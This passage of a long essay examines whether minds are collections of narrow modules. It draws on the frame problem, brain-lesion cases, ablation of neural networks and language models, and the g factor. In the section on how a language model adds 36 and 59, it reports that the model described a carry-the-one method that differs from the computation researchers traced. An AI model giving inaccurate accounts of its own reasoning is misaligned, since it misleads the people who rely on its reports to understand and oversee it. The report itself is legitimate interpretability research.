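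Samuels's point that a library reader need not read every book is more damaging to Fodor's argument. If it is right, central cognition could draw on any belief and still be computable. But readers can find books in a library because someone has already arranged them by subject, and Maria's knowledge of football was not grouped with what she knew about dinner.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that people often fail to foresee the consequences of what they do, even when they have all the information they need. A solution to the frame problem therefore doesn't have to be perfect, and rules of thumb might be good enough. Fodor accepted that people take shortcuts, but replied that this doesn't explain how a shortcut separates the facts worth considering from the rest.

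### Many specialists and one workspace

Shanahan and Baars think Fodor and Dennett made the problem look harder than it is by imagining a single process that examines possibilities one at a time. They base their alternative on global workspace theory, which Baars had developed as a theory of consciousness. In this theory, many specialist processes run at once and compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winner's contribution to all the specialists, which respond to it, and the competition starts again. In one simple version, each specialist scores its own contribution for relevance and the system picks the one with the highest score.

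Their example is someone who thinks an inkblot looks like an elephant. A single central process would have to check whether the blot was a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. In a global workspace, a specialist process for elephant shapes is always running, and it becomes active when a suitable blot appears.

Maria's dinner could work the same way. The news about the bridge goes out to every specialist, and the one that keeps track of where her friends live responds with Tom's address. The address then goes out too, and another specialist responds with the ferry, which prompts a third to supply the football match. Each step connects two closely related facts, and together the steps lead from a traffic report to a stew without testing 10^30 combinations.

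The best reply to Fodor is that a global workspace might choose among the specialists without itself being a general system, because the part that joins them only has to pick the largest number. A collection of narrow solutions would need such a way of choosing to do everything a person does.

However, much of the difficulty moves into the scoring. The specialist for football has to give tonight's match a high score when it receives the news about the ferry, and that score has to be comparable with those from the specialists for fish and road traffic. This is easy if the football specialist has already stored a link between football and crowded ferries, but much harder if nobody has made the connection before. Shanahan and Baars acknowledge that a relevant conclusion may be hidden in the consequences of several beliefs, none of which looks relevant. They set this difficulty aside because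 they think how far people can follow the consequences of their beliefs is a separate question from how they select relevant information from a large store. But people do sometimes find such conclusions, and a theory of central cognition should explain how.

Analogies are the hardest test, because they depend on connecting subjects nobody had thought were related. ARCS, a program that retrieves analogies from memory, needs time proportional to n²m⁴ in the worst case, where n is the number of stored situations and m is the number of statements in the largest one. Doubling n therefore makes the worst case take four times as long, and doubling m makes it take 16 times as long. Shanahan and Baars admit that ARCS gives their proposal only modest support. They prefer LISA, a program that searches memory in parallel and then works out the analogy one piece at a time.

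Some evidence from brain scans also supports the idea of a broadcast. In a 2001 experiment by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, words that people saw without being aware of them activated only visual areas that deal with words. The same words activated much more of the brain when people were aware of them. The experiment did not test whether the brain broadcasts the most relevant information.

### The first-step fallacy

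A workspace that can plan a dinner with a few specialists might not work with everything a person knows. Early artificial intelligence researchers produced many demonstrations of this kind, and Dreyfus accused them of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes it as the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle researchers kept meeting. Programs did well in small domains, such as board games, where the facts that might matter were fixed in advance.

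As a point of logic, Dreyfus was right, and no later success could prove him wrong. Climbing a tree is not evidence that one can reach the moon by climbing. But he also believed that the research of his day was on the wrong path, and evidence can count against that claim. A better chess program would not be enough. A system that became good at many unrelated tasks it wasn't built for, especially tasks that need common sense, would be much more telling. Sceptics who don't name such a result in advance can always dismiss the latest success as another tree climbed. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that no single advance in design can produce general intelligence, but also makes five predictions and specifies what would refute each.

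Language models come close to passing this test. Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model trained only to predict text may also learn to translate or solve mathematical problems. Leading models have matched or exceeded people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. In a *Nature* commentary reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks conclude that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that their conclusion depends on functionalism, roughly the view that something is a mind because of what it does. This objection is stronger against the claim that the models are minds than against the claim that their abilities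 are general.

Critics still use Dreyfus's argument against optimistic predictions about what language models will do next. The Bullshit Machines gives several examples of these predictions, including that models that could not yet do mathematics would get better at it. The models did get better, but Dreyfus could still reply that this success does not guarantee the next one.

Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, identify a more specific gap in Dreyfus's reasoning. Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in principle solve any problem if the data and rules were explicit. He was pessimistic about machines because he thought experts' skill could not be put into rules. But a machine can also use records of what experts have done, without anyone stating the rules they followed. The chess computer Deep Blue consulted 700,000 grandmaster games,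 and ChatGPT learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Martin and Williams conclude that Dreyfus would have had to revise his critique.

### What language models leave of Fodor's problem

Most language models rely on a mechanism called attention. The model divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. For each token, attention weights the other tokens by their relevance in context, then updates the token's numbers with a weighted combination of information from them. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", the model has to connect "it" with "class".

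With 100 tokens, one such operation needs at most 10,000 weights, far fewer than the 10^30 possible combinations. A model repeats the operation many times, and later layers work on the results of earlier ones. It can therefore combine several facts without listing every possible group of them.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that artificial intelligence has sidestepped the frame problem. A language model goes straight to the most plausible continuations, instead of deducing every possible consequence and then looking for the useful ones, as Dennett's robots did. "Sidestepped" seems the right word, because the model learns from human writing, and writers have already left out most of what doesn't matter. Hardly anyone who describes a ruined dinner mentions that the walls stayed the same colour. Like Deep Blue's grandmaster games, the text records people's judgements about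 what is relevant, but not how they made them.

*What active inference still can't do* (2025) examines active inference, the theory that perception and action both serve to reduce errors in the brain's predictions. It concludes that neither this theory nor any other framework in cognitive science has explained how people find what is relevant in unfamiliar situations.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests large language models by turning the frame problem into a written prompt. This is a reasonable start, but whoever writes the prompt has already reduced the situation to a few sentences. Dennett's robot story is also famous, so a model may have been trained on it.

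Sceptics can also cite Millière and Buckner's report that superficial changes to a task's wording or structure can make a model's performance collapse, which suggests that the model sometimes relies on the wrong features of a problem. But Millière and Buckner add that a failure may have causes unrelated to the ability being tested, and they reject the argument that models can only predict tokens because they first learned to do that.

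Fodor's pessimism about machines now looks mistaken. A language model can use computation to suggest a stew based on a traffic report, a guest list and a football fixture. But his argument against modules still holds up fairly well. The model's attention mechanism lets information from any part of the input affect the processing of any other part, which is close to the opposite of encapsulation. This does not show that people find what is relevant in the same way.

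Fodor's "First Law" also still has some support. Researchers have found circuits inside language models that make verbs agree with their subjects, and Fodor would have expected grammar to be among the easier things to explain. Researchers understand much less about how a model comes to connect football with dinner.

Attention also applies only to the current input. If Maria tells a model that the bridge is closed, its weights do not normally change, and in a new conversation the next day it may suggest that Tom drive across. Developers can save notes from earlier conversations and add them to later inputs. But years of notes may not all fit, and something has to select the ones that matter for tonight's dinner.

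## What damage to brains and trained networks shows about separate abilities

One way to find out whether a system has separate parts is to damage it and see what stops working. Neurologists have studied people with brain injuries this way since at least 1861, when the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who could say almost nothing except "tan" but seemed to understand what others said. Neurologists have to rely on injuries caused by accidents and strokes, while researchers who study trained networks can choose which part to damage. In an ablation, they disable part of a network, test what is left, and can then put the part back.

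If abilities depend on separate parts, damage should sometimes remove one ability and leave the rest. Fodor counted such selective loss among the signs of a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists people who lost the ability to see colour, perceive motion or use complex grammar but were otherwise mentally normal.

### Losing objects and losing faces

In January 1988 a history student known as CK suffered a head injury in a road accident while jogging. His eyesight stayed sharp, but he could no longer recognise most objects by sight. *Intact Visual Imagery and Impaired Visual Perception in a Patient* (Behrmann, Moscovitch and Winocur, 1994) reports that CK named 18 of 60 line drawings, while people of his age and schooling average 56.6. He called a dart a feather duster and a piece of asparagus a rose twig with thorns. He named 16 of 23 real objects by sight but all 23 by touch,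 so he hadn't forgotten what they were. He could not read any of 24 printed words.

CK had no trouble recognising faces. Behrmann and her colleagues showed him photographs of 17 famous people, some of them obscure shots, and he named all 17. The comparison group averaged 16.4. Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann then gave him 19 experiments on faces, reported in *What is special about face recognition?* (1997). He recognised 66 faces in one larger set of famous people and 53 in another, while the comparison group averaged 54 on each. He scored 49 out of 54 on a standard test of matching strangers' faces across different angles and lighting, where the norm for men is 45.6. In pictures of faces made up of objects, he saw the face but rarely noticed the objects.

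DY, a sales executive, had the opposite problem after a brain haemorrhage in 2001. He once walked past his wife in the street, though they had been shopping together shortly before. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* (Jansari, Miller and colleagues, 2015) reports his scores on the Cambridge Face Memory Test, in which people study new faces and then pick each one out from a group of three. DY got 12 of 18 right in the easiest part, where the comparison group averaged 17.7. In the next part he got 7 of 30, where the group averaged 17.6 and guessing would yield about 10. But he was within the normal range at naming cars, national flags, famous buildings and football shirts.

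Neither man's case would prove much by itself. All faces have the same features in the same arrangement, so telling them apart may simply be harder than telling a chair from a table. Suppose a single recognition system has 100 units of capacity, and recognising objects takes 40 units while recognising faces takes 60. An injury that left 50 units would spare object recognition but not face recognition, as in DY. No injury could do the reverse, as in CK, because any damage that left enough capacity for faces would leave more than enough for objects. A pair of opposite cases like this is called a double dissociation, and it rules out the explanation that one task is just harder than the other.

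It is less clear what the two parts are. Moscovitch and his colleagues turned faces upside down, or cut photographs of faces into pieces and spread the pieces apart, keeping the eyes above the nose and the nose above the mouth. CK did far worse than other people on these faces, scoring six standard deviations below the average on the cut-up ones. DY named 23 of 25 famous faces when they were whole and 22 when they were cut up. He took about ten seconds longer than the comparison group on the whole faces but only about two seconds longer on the cut-up ones.

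CK seems to have kept a procedure that takes in the arrangement of a face as a whole, and DY one that works through the parts. DY could sometimes recognise people from parts of their faces. On a test that matched faces and objects for difficulty, his score for faces was within the normal range. But he took seven seconds to suggest Marilyn Monroe, and explained that he was going by her beauty spot and the shape of her lips. He once mistook Jansari, who has a goatee and a gold earring, for George Michael.

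DY also had difficulty seeing things other than faces as wholes. He named only 14 of 30 objects from their silhouettes, below the normal range, and had trouble with large letters made up of small ones. The brain may therefore divide visual recognition by method rather than by subject, with faces depending unusually heavily on one of the methods. This fits quite well with the idea of a narrow algorithm, but less well with the idea of a module that deals only with faces.

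### Expertise and other objections

The psychologist Isabel Gauthier proposed that the supposed face system is really a system for expertise. The fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, responds more strongly to faces than to most other things. In 1999 Gauthier and her colleagues taught people to tell apart "Greebles", invented objects that look a little like figurines, and found that the training increased the region's response to them. They later reported that it also responds to cars in car experts and to birds in bird experts. Most people are experts on faces, so the region may handle any set of similar things that a person has learned to tell apart.

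CK's hobbies count against a simple version of this proposal. Before the accident he could, by his own account, recognise most of the aircraft in the *Jane's* reference books, and he had collected thousands of toy soldiers. Afterwards he scored no better than chance on aircraft, and he could tell a Roman soldier from a Greek one only by touch. If his intact face system had handled everything he was an expert on, he should still have been able to recognise aircraft. Gauthier could reply that CK had always recognised them by their parts. Moscovitch and his colleagues also cite a patient who could no longer recognise faces but could still tell sheep apart, and another who could no longer recognise cows but could still recognise faces.

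Patients as clear-cut as CK and DY are rare. Some people have great difficulty recognising faces from childhood, without any known injury. *Progress in perceptual research* describes a review of 238 such cases, most of which showed some sign of trouble recognising objects too. Results from a single research group have also conflicted. Gerlach, Klargaard and Starrfelt (2016), in *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, tested ten people and found no clear dissociation in any of them. Gerlach and Starrfelt (2024), in *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition*, repeated the tests with 21 new people, whose object recognition was within the range of the comparison group. Associations between face and object problems don't refute the double dissociation, because two separate parts can easily go wrong together, especially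 if they are close together or develop in the same way, but they do make it risky to draw conclusions from a few striking patients.

The psychologist David Plaut objected to inferring separate abilities from opposite patterns of impairment. In 1993 he and Tim Shallice built a small neural network that took in written words and produced their meanings as lists of features. It had a direct route from spelling to meaning, plus "clean-up" units that pulled a roughly correct meaning towards the nearest exact one. When they damaged the direct route, the network did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones. When they severely damaged the clean-up units, it did worse on concrete words. Neurologists have seen both patterns in patients. The network produced them without separate stores for abstract and concrete words, so the patterns alone are not enough to show that the brain has such stores.

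Both parts of Plaut and Shallice's network worked on every word, and it had no separate stores for concrete and abstract words. Concrete words had many more features, so the clean-up units could reconstruct them from fragments, and the network came to rely on those units to process concrete words. Abstract words had few features and needed an accurate signal from the direct route. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as showing that opposite deficits do not require separate modules.

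Plaut's objection seems right, but his network did have two parts that did different jobs. A double dissociation is still good evidence that a system has parts that contribute unequally to two tasks, though it doesn't show that either part is dedicated to either task. This also applies to CK and DY, whose injuries may have separated two methods of seeing.

Brain scans also give reason to doubt that each ability has its own part of the brain. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson reviewed 1,469 imaging experiments and reported that a typical region of the cortex was active in tasks from about nine of eleven domains, such as vision, language and memory. He proposed that evolution and learning reuse old circuits for new purposes. A region that is active in many tasks might do the same small operation in all of them, much as a spreadsheet and a game can use the same adding circuit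 in a computer. Abilities could therefore still be broken down into simple parts, but many abilities would share those parts.

### Language without reasoning, and reasoning without language

Recognising faces and recognising objects are both visual abilities, so showing that they are separable does not establish whether broader faculties are. Language and reasoning are a more important test because many philosophers have thought that complex thought takes place in language.

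In 2005, Rosemary Varley and her colleagues described three men with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. The men had large injuries to the left side of the brain and had lost most of their grammar. They had trouble with sentences in which only grammar shows who did what to whom. But they could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets, where the answer depends on the structure of the expression. In an earlier study by Varley and Michael Siegal, a man with severe aphasia could still reason about causes and work out what other people believed.

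These patients show that an adult can still work through a structured calculation after losing most of the grammar needed to understand a comparably structured sentence. Their cases don't show that a child could learn arithmetic without language, because the patients had learned it before they lost their language.

Imaging studies have identified the regions involved by scanning people as they read sentences and lists of made-up words, then looking for places that respond more to the sentences. These places, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, are called the language network. According to Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, studies have found that the network responds to both speech and writing, is similar across languages, and responds about equally to grammar and to the meanings of words. It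 does not respond in the same way to mathematics, music or computer code. Hanna and his colleagues add that the idea is somewhat controversial, as some critics think it relies too heavily on one kind of brain scan and others doubt that the use of language can be separated from the rest of thought in this way.

Scans show which regions are active during a task, but to find out whether the task needs those regions, researchers have to study patients with brain damage. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) compared the language network with a set of frontal and parietal regions called the multiple-demand network in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* explains that the multiple-demand network is active in many kinds of difficult tasks, including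 holding things in memory, suppressing a response and switching attention.

Woolgar and her colleagues used scans from large groups of people to estimate how likely each point in the brain was to belong to the multiple-demand network or the language network. They then laid the injuries of 80 patients over these maps. A 10-cubic-centimetre injury in tissue with a 50% chance of belonging to the multiple-demand network would count as 5 cubic centimetres of damage to it. This weighted damage to the multiple-demand network predicted how much fluid reasoning a patient had lost, while weighted damage to the language network did not. For verbal fluency, tested by asking people to produce as many words of a given kind as they can, damage to the language network predicted the loss and damage to the multiple-demand network did not.

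The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Do we need language to think?* (2018) describes this as a double dissociation between the two networks. The reasoning half is more convincing than the language half, because verbal fluency doesn't test only language. A person also has to search their memory and avoid repeating themselves, so neurologists also use it to test how well the frontal lobes control behaviour.

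Later and larger work supports the link between fluid reasoning and the frontal lobes, but not the whole multiple-demand network. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* gives results for 227 patients and 165 healthy people on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a pattern. It reports lower scores only among patients with frontal injuries, especially on the right. This finding is narrower than what Woolgar and her colleagues proposed, because the multiple-demand network also includes parietal regions.

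The effects are also moderate. By a standard calculation from the published statistics, whether someone had a frontal injury, an injury elsewhere or no injury explains about 9% of the variation in scores. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, a smaller comparison of about 80 people, frontal patients scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people on fluid reasoning and 1.30 below on verbal fluency. The fluency gap stayed highly significant after the researchers adjusted for fluid reasoning, so weaker reasoning does not explain most of the patients' difficulty with fluency. The study found no difference in fluid reasoning between patients with left-sided and right-sided injuries.

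The multiple-demand network takes part in many unrelated tasks, which would be odd if human abilities were only a collection of narrow solvers. It is a better fit for whatever chooses and combines the solvers. According to *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation*, complex behaviour requires people to select and assemble the right components at each stage, and people make more errors when given extra rules, even if they know those rules don't apply to what they are doing. Dennett's third robot had a similar problem, because it kept working on things it had already classed as irrelevant.

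However, planning a dinner for friends probably takes more than this network. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with frontal injuries who did well on intelligence tests but badly on a short list of shopping errands. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, note that loss of fluid reasoning predicts poor results on several standard frontal-lobe tests but had not predicted poor results on a more lifelike task. Whatever joins people's abilities may itself have several parts.

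### Ablating trained networks

Brains might have separate parts because evolution built them in, or because separate parts are a good way to do the work. Artificial networks can help distinguish these explanations, since their designers know what they built in.

In 2022 Katharina Dobs and her colleagues trained some networks to recognise faces and others to recognise objects. Each kind did badly at the other's task. They then trained a single network on both tasks, without reserving any part for either, and it did about as well as the separate ones. When they disabled the units that mattered most for faces, face recognition declined much more than object recognition. Disabling the units that mattered most for objects had the opposite effect. Training alone had produced a double dissociation like the one between CK and DY. Dobs and her colleagues found the same tendency, to varying degrees,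 for other categories. These results suggest that the human brain could develop separate systems without an inborn face module.

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) tested language models the way neuroscientists locate language areas in the brain. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked out the units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the strings. They set those units to zero and gave five of the models the prompt "The quick brown fox" to continue. One model kept repeating "fool". When the researchers instead disabled the same number of randomly chosen units, four models finished the sentence with a lazy dog and one with a lazy lamb. Across ten models, disabling as few as 0.125% of the units, selected this way, lowered scores on tests of grammar and comprehension by 0.8 standard deviations,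 compared with 0.1 for random units.

Reasoning was less clearly separate from other abilities. AlKhamissi and his colleagues used similar methods to look for a counterpart of the brain's multiple-demand network and for units that deal with other people's beliefs. They found good evidence for the first in only three of the ten models they tested, and for the second in only four. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, so larger ones may be organised differently.

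The experiment also can't reproduce Varley's most interesting finding, that people with aphasia could look at a sum on paper and write down the answer. A model that takes in only text needs its language units to read the question. AlKhamissi and his colleagues acknowledge that without those units it fails at every task put to it in words, whether or not it can still reason.

Other researchers have looked for smaller parts within language. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identifies 5,228 neurons, about 1.1% of those in one model, that seem to track grammatical categories such as noun and verb. Disabling them changed the category of the model's next word 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for random neurons. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), disabling the 1% of units most responsive to a particular grammatical rule reduced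 performance by only 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. Some units evidently matter more for grammar than others, but models can often still handle grammar without them.

Hanna and his colleagues give a reason to be careful with these numbers. A unit's activity is seldom exactly zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can put the rest of the network in a state that never occurred in training. Performance may then fall even if the unit doesn't contribute to the ability being tested. Random controls only partly solve this problem, because setting some units to zero may disrupt the network more than setting others to zero.

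Hanna and his colleagues instead swap in activity from a similar example. A model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". Researchers can run the first phrase while replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity recorded from the second. If the model still produces "are", the replaced parts weren't needed. By repeating this, they can narrow the model down to a circuit, a small set of connected parts that can do the task even when everything outside it has activity from the second phrase. A circuit usually makes up no more than about 5% of the model.

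Hanna and his colleagues found circuits for ten tasks in each of five models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making verbs agree, and five used language for something else, such as reasoning or recalling facts. If models were organised like the brain, the circuits for form should overlap heavily with one another and very little with the rest. The researchers found little overlap between any of the circuits. But circuits of both kinds did better on other tasks of their own kind than on tasks of the other kind. The models may therefore do similar computations in several different places. If so, the overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to how similar their computations are.

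Studies from 2026 compare damaged models with people in more detail, and some try to reproduce particular types of aphasia. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) uses a model whose layers each contain 64 small networks called "experts", with a router that picks eight of them for each token. This is about as close as a language model comes to a collection of specialists and a way of choosing between them, although nobody assigns the experts their specialities. The researchers disabled one unit at a time to see which grammatical tasks depended on it, and did the same to a similar model without experts.

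Roll and colleagues are more sceptical about the resemblance to people. They damaged five small language models in 2,528 different ways, checked 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, and compared them with 6,000 language samples from people with and without aphasia. They found every symptom they looked for, but mostly in different proportions from those in people. Damage to early layers tended to harm grammar and meaning, while damage to later layers did more harm to fluency and the sounds of words. Some damaged models resembled one type of patient more than another, but the overall match was poor. In a larger model, disabling a single layer component never produced detectable symptoms.

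People with Broca's aphasia typically speak haltingly and with little grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The two usually result from damage to different brain areas. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the attention heads (the units that carry out a model's attention operations) whose removal made the model's answers resemble each type. Across 13 pairs of searches, the two sets shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. Ties in the rankings that guided the search explain some of this overlap. Even so, when removing heads made answers more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made them more like Wernicke's too.

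Language models show some separation between their abilities in different languages. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that damaging a core shared by all the languages disrupted every one of them, while damaging the parts most important for a single language had more selective effects. The selectivity was only partial, since removing the parts for English or French made the model worse at predicting brain activity in speakers of both languages and affected its predictions for Chinese speakers less.

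Dobs's networks separated face processing from object processing, much as the brain seems to. Language models do not seem to divide up language the way aphasia suggests people do, so the division between Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia is probably due to something about human brains, and a system can produce good language without that division.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, traced individual computations through the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for "features", patterns of activity that people can interpret, and for each feature's influence on later ones. One example was the sum 36 + 59.

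The model does not start with the last digits and carry a 1, as people learn to do at school. It works along two main paths at the same time:

1. One path deals with rough size. It treats the numbers as about 36 and about 60, and concludes that the answer is somewhere near 92.
2. The other path deals only with the last digits. One feature responds when a number ending in 6 is being added to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.

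The model then combines the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the answer is 95.

This works because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the rough path can be wrong by up to four in either direction and the last digit will still determine the answer. The model doesn't have to carry a 1, because the rough path already takes both full numbers into account. The last-digit path doesn't need to calculate either, because there are only 100 possible pairs of last digits, or 55 if the order doesn't matter, and the model can memorise the last digit of each pair's sum.

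In Marr's terms, the model and the schoolchild compute the same function with different algorithms. Each of the model's two paths is also simple enough to satisfy Dennett, since one makes an estimate and the other looks something up. The model acquired both paths while learning to predict text, without a programmer designing either, and the same model can also translate a letter. A general system can therefore contain narrow algorithms, and its success at a task does not show that the task needed a general method.

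The same last-digit feature, the one for 6 and 9, also became active when nobody had asked for a sum. In one case the model had to supply the year in a reference to a journal article, which it could work out by adding the volume number to the year before the journal first appeared. A calculator could do that addition but couldn't determine from a list of references that addition was needed. The addition circuit doesn't explain how the model determines this either, because the circuit only begins to work once other parts of the model have supplied the right two numbers.

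The method has limits. Anthropic's researchers traced influences through a simplified stand-in for the model and said this gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Arithmetic is also an unusually favourable case, because anyone can work out the correct intermediate results.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer was that it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from written instructions for doing sums, but it had developed its actual method on its own.

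## What correlations between test scores show about general ability

Brain damage can impair some abilities and spare others, but healthy people's test scores seem to show that abilities are linked. When a large group takes a varied set of mental tests, people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Those with better verbal skills also tend to have better memories, think faster and be better at picturing shapes. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that scores on different tests were correlated, and proposed a single underlying quantity, general intelligence or *g*, to explain why.

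People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no tendency to do so. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Researchers have found the same pattern in many cultures, and in dogs, orangutans and deer. If the mind were a set of modules that developed independently and shared nothing, we would expect correlations near zero.

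### Extracting a general factor

Suppose a psychologist gives a group of people k tests, and every pair of tests correlates at r. She first rescales each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The total variance is then k. Next she looks for the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of this variance as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Since all the correlations are equal, every test gets the same weight, 1/√k. The variance of the weighted sum is 1 + (k − 1)r, where the 1 comes from the tests' own variances and the rest comes from their correlations. The first factor's share of the total is therefore:

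(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With four tests that correlate at 0.9, this is (1 + 2.7)/4, or about 92%. Ten tests that correlate at 0.47 give 52%, which is within the 40% to 60% that Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives as the usual range for people. Real correlations are unequal, so a computer has to find the weights, and tests that correlate more strongly with the rest get larger ones. (Strictly speaking, this method is principal component analysis. Factor analysis is similar but first sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test.)

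The share also depends on the number of tests. Two uncorrelated tests still give 50%, because the larger of two factors always accounts for at least half the variance. The average correlation is therefore better for comparing studies that use different numbers of tests.

A share of 50% describes only differences between people, so an ability that everyone has to the same degree contributes nothing to it. The figure therefore does not mean that a general mechanism carries out half of the mind's work. Erdil argued that people vary little in old skills such as seeing and moving. If so, a large part of the mind could consist of specialised parts that hardly affect the correlations.

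### One cause or many

Spearman explained the correlations by proposing that one general ability contributes to every test. If each test correlates with this ability at 0.7, and the rest of each score comes from luck and skills specific to that test, any two tests will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. He thought of the ability as "mental energy", while later psychologists suggested processing speed or the efficiency of neurons.

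In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation for these correlations that doesn't involve a general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small processes, and how good someone is at one is unrelated to how good they are at another. Each test uses 500 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will have about 250 processes in common, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. People who do well on both tests happen to be good at many of the shared processes.

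A third explanation is mutualism, which Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed in 2006. Abilities may start out unrelated and then strengthen one another as they develop. A child learns new words by reading, for instance, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Suppose two abilities start out uncorrelated and equally variable, and each ends up as four parts its own starting level and one part the other's. Their final levels will correlate at (4 × 1 + 1 × 4)/(4² + 1²) = 8/17, or about 0.47.

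Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, resembles Thomson's explanation, except that some processes are much more widely shared than others. Nearly every difficult test requires people to control their attention and hold information in mind, but only some require a large vocabulary. A weakness in a widely shared process will lower scores on many tests. The multiple-demand network, which is active in many kinds of difficult tasks, may carry out some of these processes.

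All four explanations can produce correlations of about 0.5 between every pair of tests. The first factor of ten such tests would account for 55% of the variance, whichever explanation was true. The calculation uses only the correlations, so it can't show what caused them.

General factors drawn from independently written sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95. This is good evidence that *g* does not depend on the particular tests chosen, but weak evidence for a single general ability over Thomson's explanation. In the example with 1,000 processes, total scores on two separate sets of 20 tests would also correlate at about 0.95, because each set would use nearly all the processes.

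Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a cause. Under Thomson's theory, mutualism and process overlap, *g* summarises the correlations between test scores, but no single ability causes them. Even if the correlations have a common cause, it might not be a part of the mind that thinks. Good schooling or a serious childhood illness, for example, could affect hundreds of separate modules at once.

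Injuries to the frontal lobes seem to reduce fluid reasoning more than injuries elsewhere in the brain do, which is easier to explain if some processes are more widely shared across tests than others. The pattern counts against the simplest version of Thomson's theory, but it fits both process overlap and a single general ability.

The positive manifold therefore fits easily with a mind made of many simple parts that different abilities share, but is hard to reconcile with one made of wholly independent solvers. If the brain reuses old circuits for new purposes, as Michael Anderson proposes, we would expect something like this pattern. None of this bears on whether a single task has a narrow solution.

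### General factors in language models

Researchers have repeated Spearman's analysis with language models instead of people. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the scores better than a single factor. Scores on different tasks were still mostly positively correlated, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56.

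Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of a much larger sample, 591 models, on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common sense. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. The formula for equal correlations would give 75%, but their method assigns some of the shared variance to a second factor, for knowledge and reading.

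The correlations may be higher than in people partly because the tests were more reliable. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so luck has less effect on its score. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still above the human figure. The tests were also less varied than a good set of tests for people, and none measured spatial ability. Many of the 591 models were probably modified versions of one another, even after the researchers had removed near-duplicates, so they were not fully independent cases.

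A more basic problem is that scores may correlate because companies try to make each new model better at everything. A firm could sell basic, standard and premium software bundles, each containing a separate translator, calculator and chess program. If it put its best programs in the premium bundle and its worst in the basic one, scores on the three tasks would correlate strongly across the bundles, even though the programs in each bundle shared no underlying ability.

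Release dates can have the same effect as prices in this example. Epoch AI combines many test results into one capability score, which was 126 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Any two tests on which models have improved this much will correlate in a sample of old and new models, even if nothing inside the models connects the two abilities.

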